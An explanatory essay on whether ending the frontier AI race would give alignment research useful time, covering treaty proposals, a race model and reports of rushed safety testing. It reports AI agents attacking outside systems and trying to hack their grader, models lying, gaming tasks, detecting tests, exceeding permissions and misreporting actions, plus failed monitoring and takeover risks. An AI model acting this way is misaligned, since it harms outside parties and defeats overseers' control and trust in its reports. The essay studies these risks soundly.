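# Whether Ending the Frontier AI Race Buys Useful Time for Alignment Research

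## What ending the race would mean and why time matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems and compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable. Alignment research is work on making them reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is usually also a better product. Still, many people who study the risks of AI think capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, and some propose that governments end the competition so that alignment research has time to catch up.

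Alignment requires research because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can say with certainty why the finished system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers learn much about their models by testing them, and the tests have found models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave that incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. He argued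 that a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage.

The other reason was speed. AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If these systems took over most of the research that improves them, each generation could produce the next one sooner, and progress could accelerate rapidly. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, and its feared endpoint is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Scher and colleagues think going from automated research to substantially superhuman AI might take months or a few years. Amodei said the process had already begun, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

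People disagree about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and the value of a delay depends largely on its speed. In a fast one, the systems most worth studying might exist for only weeks before stronger ones replaced them, so a delay of a few months would multiply the time available to study them. In a slow one, researchers would have most of that time even without a delay.

A company cannot easily gain this time alone. Its lead is the time the next developer would need to reach its present level, and if it stops for longer than that, a rival who may be less careful will overtake it. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk. Its *AI 2040* starts from this view, which explains why people who want more time tend to look to governments.

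### One project, a managed deal or a halt

The most literal way to end the race is to allow only one developer of frontier AI. An international project, as the term is used here, would be that sole developer, run by several states. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes what such a body might look like and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise.

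The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its AI. Members could train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic) only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries that kept to this limit would receive a share of the profits even if they didn't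 join, and countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought wants at least a short-term monopoly chiefly for the "breathing space" it would give the developer, and suggests that even being able to pause for a few months at a time during the intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. But a monopoly only makes delay possible. The draft treaty requires a scaling policy backed by two-thirds of the votes but doesn't set the speed itself, and the project is meant to fund significantly larger training runs than companies would. A monopoly that chose to hurry could therefore develop AI faster than competing companies would have. China could join but would not be a founder, and if it stayed out, the race would continue between blocs instead of companies.

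The note's author has grown more hesitant since first writing it, partly because the intelligence explosion now looks more likely to be muted and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment, either of which would make delay less valuable. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the whole series as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual publications are.

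Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the companies would stay in business but compete on different terms. The United States and China would make a verified deal, dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier, and all of them would then scale up slowly together. The plan relies mainly on the parties letting each other see all AI research. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in support of the plan, this would also help them decide what to regulate, since they could hardly agree on limits for work they couldn't see. This openness would erase most leads and prevent developers from getting ahead in secret. But none could rely on a lead to give it time to slow down, so restraint would depend on the deal holding. As a backstop, the parties would enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modeled on nuclear deterrence.

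In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. When the group released the scenario in July 2026, it stressed that it was recommending the plan and not predicting that governments would adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan describes the extra years as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power more widely.

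A halt goes furthest. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop general AI systems from becoming more capable. In debates about Plan A, a long halt like this is called Plan S. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Several models near the frontier in 2025 already exceeded the 10^24 limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or could defeat the monitoring. People could keep using existing AI, and specialised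 systems such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt.

The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including an alignment field with years of solved problems behind it, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to take development forward. So a halt need not be an alternative to an international project, since it could come first.

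The draft agreement has a weakness that it partly acknowledges. Written in late 2025, it was meant to stop training before anyone had built a system able to automate much of AI research, because after that, limiting training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people run existing systems. The draft describes such controls as more invasive and does not rely mainly on them. If Amodei is right about what has happened since, a halt that began now would probably need some of them.

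### Where matters stood in December 2026

None of the three arrangements existed in December 2026, although the heads of the leading companies were asking for limits of some kind. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei published a first call to slow down on 12 September, that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip humans, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control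 of AI. Eleven weeks after the first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Politics was one obstacle. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that only large companies can afford.

Governments agreed to even less. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement limits AI development.

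In their appeals, the companies' leaders have mostly endorsed pacing rather than an end to the race. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping all development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Under pacing the companies would still compete, only more slowly, so an estimate of the time gained from a speed limit does not apply to a monopoly or a halt.

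### From calendar time to useful time

The delay from an arrangement to end the race is how much later superintelligence would arrive than under continued competition, if everyone kept to the terms and nothing leaked. This delay is the starting point for estimating how much useful time the arrangement would provide, but a year's delay does not automatically yield a year's worth of alignment research.

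Some of the delay is lost to outsiders working with excluded compute, meaning AI chips that the project or agreement does not control because they are hidden, exempt or owned by non-members. Some is also lost to rising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. As methods improve, a fixed cap on computation permits stronger systems every year, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Membership matters just as much. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

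Whatever delay is left has to be weighted by how productive alignment research is while it lasts:

useful time = (delay created − delay lost) × productivity of alignment research

A productivity of 1 means that a year of alignment research achieves as much as it would have under competition. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement delays superintelligence by eight years, but developers outside the agreement and better algorithms shorten that delay by three years. If alignment research has a productivity of 0.5 during the remaining five years, the agreement would add two and a half years of useful time.

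Ending the race could make alignment researchers more or less productive. A halt would deny them newer models to study and to use as assistants, and a large intergovernmental body might be slow. But a project could move people from capabilities to alignment and give them access to the best systems. Forethought has also suggested restricting only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. In the introduction to its series, Forethought says it is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If it is, the delay could be long and researchers could still be well equipped.

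The formula is a simplification and can mislead, because it counts only the added years, while an arrangement also changes the years that would have passed anyway. In the same example, if superintelligence were five years away under competition, the agreement would make it ten. If alignment research ran at half pace for all ten years, it would achieve five years' worth of work, the same as under the race, so the agreement would gain nothing. Productivity is also unlikely to stay constant, because what researchers can learn depends on which systems they can study.

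The main positions differ widely on how much useful time would be enough. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might not be enough and that governments should prepare for one lasting decades. Others hold that the time would be wasted or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

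Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have been wasted, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, predicts that the attempt would fail at its own aims and also destroy things its author cares about. Even supporters of slowing down concede that delay has drawbacks. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a slowdown that held back medical uses along with the dangerous ones would delay some of those cures.

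## How competition sets the pace of AI development

Competition speeds up AI development mostly through ordinary business decisions driven by the fear of falling behind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

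Customers' behavior gives companies some reason for this fear. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports findings from Vercel, a cloud company whose clients build software on AI models. Vercel found that models had a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. Many of these customers may have moved to a newer model from the same company. Still, a company that held back a finished model for three months would be delaying it for longer than the models handling most of this traffic had existed.

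Keeping up also takes investment, which companies must commit to long before they know what they will earn. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI*, an analyst's newsletter, put Anthropic's annual revenue at $81 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion. The figures for OpenAI were about $70 billion and $750 billion. Each company had promised to spend roughly eleven times its annual revenue. Only rapid growth can pay for that, so these commitments give both companies another reason to hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the result as an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slowdown.

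Rivalry also affects when companies release models and what they charge. Ten days after that call, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their best models within hours of each other. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) calls this an all-out price war. Neither release was a major step up in capability, so this doesn't show that the companies had broken their word about the frontier. Anthropic also said its model had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date. But an economist quoted in the article thought the price cuts were making it harder for both companies to profit from their models, and lower profits would make the commitments harder to pay for.

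In the last step, companies become less willing to wait. A company that spends three months on extra testing loses far more if its rivals keep going than if they all wait, which is why Amodei wants the slowdown to be coordinated. Companies do sometimes accept this loss. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, even when the leader is trying to set a good example.

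### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this trade of safety for speed with a small mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

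A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions, but when μ is large, teams gain little by doing so.

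Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its precautions alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces ε more risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

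*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being reckless.

The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a smaller lead means fewer precautions.

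The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and capability varies over twice the range of precautions (μ = 2):

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With five uninformed teams, halving the enmity would reduce the risk from 60 to 20 percent. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. In the model, uninformed teams are always the safest, but when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

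This result seems to count against Plan A, which relies on the parties seeing all of each other's research, but it assumes that each team acts alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

Taken literally, the model overstates the current risk. Parekh's scoreboard gives the best AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, so the leader's margin is close to zero and the model predicts that it will take almost no precautions, yet both companies test their systems. The model leaves out customers who want reliable products, regulators, and the chance to learn from a small accident before a large one. It is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for predicting its size.

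The model determines who finishes first and how carefully they work, but not when they finish. A lone team would have no rival to beat and nothing to gain by cutting precautions, so the model supports the idea that ending the race would make developers more careful. It doesn't show whether they would also finish later.

### Spending a lead

The case in which everyone knows everything is a simple version of what people call spending the lead: slowing down on purpose while ahead, in order to do safety work before others catch up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, has sorted strategies by how much time of this kind they assume. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ties each to a level of political will:

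| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | No lead set aside |

Only Plan A comes close to ending the race. Under Plan B the United States would still be racing other countries, and under Plans C and D the companies would still be racing each other. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and time alone does not explain the gap, because the plans with more time also assume leaders who care more about safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the effort put into safety, and how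 much developers can sacrifice for it, matter more than the length of a slowdown.

Plan C describes how a company might use a lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises rough research notes, assumes a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company keeps improving its AI until the system could take over both AI research and safety research, then pauses. During the pause, it tries to make the AI trustworthy enough for a handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems direct further AI development and safety work. The company should use most of its lead before the handoff and leave some for the AI systems, which will also need time to proceed safely. According to the notes, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company does all this.

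Slowing down can also shrink a leader's advantage less than expected. If a follower advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, it will slow down when the leader does, and the *Distillation* treats an early slowdown in that situation as giving up almost none of the lead. If the follower does its own research, each month the leader waits brings the follower a month closer. The notes also consider a company that stops improving its models, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety research. They describe this as unlikely because chief executives will by default push hard to stay ahead.

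### Whether a monopoly would be slower

Even if competition makes developers hurry, a single project might not be slow. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this point in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on merging the Western projects while China remains outside. The merged project would have all their chips, which could speed it up. It would face no Western competitor, but teams inside it might still race each other, and regulation might have reduced the racing between companies even without a merger.

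Pooling chips could speed up research. Suppose three companies with equal computing power merge into one project, and research output grows with the square root of computing power. The project would have three times as much computing power as one company and produce √3, or about 1.7, times as much research. It would finish twelve months of one company's work in about seven. Bureaucracy would have to waste around 42 percent of the project's output to slow it to one company's pace. The square root is an assumption to allow for diminishing returns to extra chips, and Hadshar and Davidson do not give such a rule.

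Comparing the project with one company may also overstate how much the merger would speed up progress. If the three companies made entirely different discoveries and quickly learned of each other's, the industry would have three companies' worth of research to build on, and the merger would cut this to 1.7. If all three made the same discoveries, the industry would have only one company's worth, and the merger would raise it to 1.7. So the effect on pace depends heavily on how much competitors duplicate each other's work and how fast their ideas spread. In either case, the merger would help with large training runs, because the project could put all the chips into one model.

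On the same assumption, the project could use a third of its chips to match one company's pace and the rest for alignment research, instead of going faster. Competing companies would find this much harder, because any company that did it alone would fall behind.

Hadshar and Davidson also think going faster at first could help, because the United States could build a longer lead over China and pause later. Suppose an American company needs 24 months to reach some dangerous level of capability and the nearest Chinese developer needs 30. If American companies merged into one project that worked 1.7 times as fast, it would need about 14 months, which would put it 16 months ahead instead of six. China would still arrive after 30 months, so the merger would add no time overall, but researchers could spend more of that time with the most capable systems. China might respond by merging its own projects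 or trying harder to steal American models, which could erase the gain. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause once ahead.

Critics of the note expect centralisation to slow progress greatly. A project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to pursue and how to fix failed training runs. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, whereas a monopoly has one management and no rival to expose its mistakes. Some cite nuclear fusion, where they think decades of funding for one reactor design crowded out better ones. Others answer that progress in fusion also had to wait for better magnets and electronics.

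Centralisation's net effect on the speed of American AI development is hard to settle in advance, and Hadshar and Davidson call it unclear. They lean against centralisation mainly because it would concentrate power. The time available to alignment research also depends on why a monopoly is slow. A project that deliberately holds back its capabilities research can keep its alignment teams at full strength, while one that is slow because of poor management will probably slow down both kinds of research.

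### Pressures that would outlast the race

Some reasons for speed, such as the need for revenue, have little to do with competitors. An international project would have to pay for its chips, and the profit-sharing in Forethought's draft treaty would give many governments a financial interest in early sales. This pressure would probably be weaker than it is now, because a monopoly could sell older models at high prices without releasing its best ones.

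Military uses are another source of competitive pressure. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to want heavy involvement in AI for national security, whether there is one project or several. The *Distillation* lists weapons research among the ways to buy time, since better weapons could help a project or a country extend its lead. It also notes the danger if AI systems took control of those weapons. A government that followed this advice would have a reason to want more capable AI while it was trying to buy time.

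The hope of medical benefits would also remain. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Patients whose diseases are not yet curable have reason to want faster progress however many developers there are, and they would tell their governments so throughout a long delay.

Countries would also still fear outsiders, and fear that the deal might not last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after thirty years, and argues that it would be better to reach superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to think a deal between the United States and China could fail much earlier, since presidents change and popular support for a pause may fade. *Five counterintuitive insights* considers a breakdown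 a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects. A country that expects the deal to fail will want to be ahead when it does, so it may push for faster progress within the deal's terms.

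## Evidence that competition has cut safety work at AI companies

Given these incentives, one would expect AI companies to skimp on safety. There is fairly good evidence that at least one of them has rushed its safety work, and plenty of evidence that employees feel pressure from rivals. There is less evidence that this pressure caused the rushing. The cause matters because ending the race would fix only the part of the problem that comes from rivalry.

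### Time spent on testing

The earliest detailed reports concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to a *Washington Post* article carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol. It was meant to catch catastrophic dangers, such as a model that could teach users to build bioweapons. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The company's leaders had already set the launch date, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

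OpenAI gave a different account. A representative of its preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks, said the evaluations took one week and that this was enough time to complete them, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). Both accounts could be true, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result. Outsiders could not judge at the time because OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

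In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had generally cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and that a current tester called the new schedule reckless. The investigation drew on eight people and also found that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). These articles all repeat one investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence, though its eight sources make it solid.

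Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the decline in testing. GPT-4 was a large step, while later models came out more often and differed less from their predecessors. Automated tests also take less time than manual ones. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing and now releases twelve, each after one week. Testing time per model has fallen by 96 percent, but the yearly total has fallen only from 26 weeks to 12. But newer models also call for more caution because they are more capable, as the tester quoted by City AM noted.

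By 2026 OpenAI was releasing models even faster. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by Sol and Luna the same month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. When launches are this close together, the time between the end of training and release is hard to interpret without also knowing how much testing took place in that time and how many results carried over from the previous model.

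The reports are good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests, but weak evidence about why. The GPT-4o sources blamed a launch date set by the company's leaders, but companies without rivals also set launch dates. City AM plausibly attributes the later cuts to a race with Google, Meta and xAI, but the tester it quotes objects to the lack of caution and doesn't mention rivals. All these reports concern OpenAI, so they can't establish how the rest of the industry behaved.

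### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Companies' written policies are more explicit about competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs. The version published in April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

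The October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a similar exception. If another company was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

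In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the most direct evidence that rivalry weakened a safety rule, because a senior executive cited it as a reason. But Anthropic also said the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem it would have faced even without competitors.

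A company that weakens a safety rule may not weaken its practice. It can keep testing as thoroughly as before after it stops promising to, and it may never use an exception it has given itself. OpenAI has to announce any use of its exception, so the public would find out if the company follows its own policy. A company may also loosen a rule for reasons unrelated to its rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the April 2025 revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and a company might do that simply because it thought other dangers were worse.

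### What employees have said

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on competitive pressure, has gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and people who lead safety or alignment work at Google and Meta. So many insiders from competing companies are probably right that the pressure exists.

The statement is less useful as evidence that competition has already harmed safety work, because it contains no accusation that anyone skipped tests, and the comments some signatories added are mostly about the future. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned models at OpenAI, worries that work on reducing the risks may fall behind and that margins for error will shrink under international competition. Some signatories, including Amodei, also run the companies in question. Amodei could order longer tests at Anthropic now, though that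 would put the company at some disadvantage, so blaming competition is convenient for an executive in his position even when it is true.

People who resign have less reason to protect the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards superintelligence. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

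Coxon, the best-known critic of the race, was more careful in his interview with Mills than in the post. He had just left Anthropic and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He had worked there for only four months, in pretraining, so he might not have seen every shortcut. He was afraid that Anthropic would compromise safety, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

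Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though not fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Even if nobody shortened a test, rivalry could do harm by persuading people to build systems that they think no one yet knows how to make safe.

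Anthropic had not commented on the departure by the following day (Philbrick, 2026), but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied publicly. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic may lack a plan because it is in a hurry, but it is equally possible from Hubinger's reply that the problem is so hard that nobody would have one yet at any speed.

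David Robinson, who left OpenAI at the start of October, was better placed to judge its testing because he had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

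Besides speed, Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than any missing rule. He also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

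The best-informed witness gave at least three reasons for the limited safety work: haste, a habit of fixing things after they break, and a lack of people who know how to run dangerous systems. Competition is an obvious cause of the haste, although impatience and the need for revenue would produce some of it anyway. Competition probably also encourages companies to release first and fix problems later, since an early release brings in customers and lessons. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to hire safety engineers from airlines or power stations. OpenAI could have afforded them, and hiring them need not have delayed a launch.

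### Whether haste caused the 2026 incidents

During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their performance, and that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

For such an incident to do harm, the agents had to attempt something nobody had asked for, the barriers around the test had to fail to contain them, and the people running the test had to fail to stop them in time. Haste explains some of these failures more convincingly than others.

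The agents' conduct came from their training, and developers do not yet know how to train a model that reliably stays within its instructions. A slower company might have found the fault earlier by studying the model for longer, but it might not have known how to fix it. Testing is also getting harder for reasons unrelated to schedules. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than before.

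The failures of containment and monitoring look more like ordinary engineering mistakes. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Robinson's essay, OpenAI released the agents by mistake, strengthened its safeguards, and soon had another failure. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand. Anthropic, according to the same account, admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its protections. Engineers have known for decades how to make an alarm trigger an automatic shutdown, so a company that had taken more time could probably have built one.

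Even here, haste is only one possible cause. Inexperienced staff also misconfigure systems, and a company that has never had a serious accident may not see the need for a second barrier. Similar incidents at several companies don't settle the question, because those companies had the same immature training methods as well as the same competitors. Investigators would need to know whether anyone had proposed the missing safeguard beforehand and, if so, why the company had not built it. If the company gave a launch date as its reason for rejecting the proposal, that would be strong evidence of haste, and stronger still if it cited a rival's launch.

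### Models that companies held back

Companies under competitive pressure have nevertheless delayed models for safety reasons. In September 2026, the same month as its price war with Anthropic, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, according to Geo News (*OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, so the company gave up something of value by cancelling the model.

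The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests could still stop a launch. It is less clear that OpenAI put safety ahead of commercial interest, since a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it has done is also a poor product for customers who would be giving it access to their files and accounts. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and after the attack on Hugging Face, another incident would have been more embarrassing. A model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

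Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold. Gibson places the delay in the second week of September, and Gangwar reports that the model was on the market before the end of the month, so the delay probably lasted a few weeks at most. A company can delay a release that long without losing its place in the race.

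The main evidence that Anthropic has resisted competitive pressure is Amodei's own statement that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this only in part. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. These hidden circumstances make counterexamples hard to count. A company short of chips or facing a technical fault may describe a delay as caution, and one that delays for safety may keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers.

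These cases show that competition does not always make companies launch whatever they have. It could still reduce safety work, because a company can stop a model that fails its tests but give those tests too little time to find subtler faults. Robinson resigned within days of the GPT-6.1 cancellation and still thought OpenAI was not taking enough care.

### Separating rivalry from other causes

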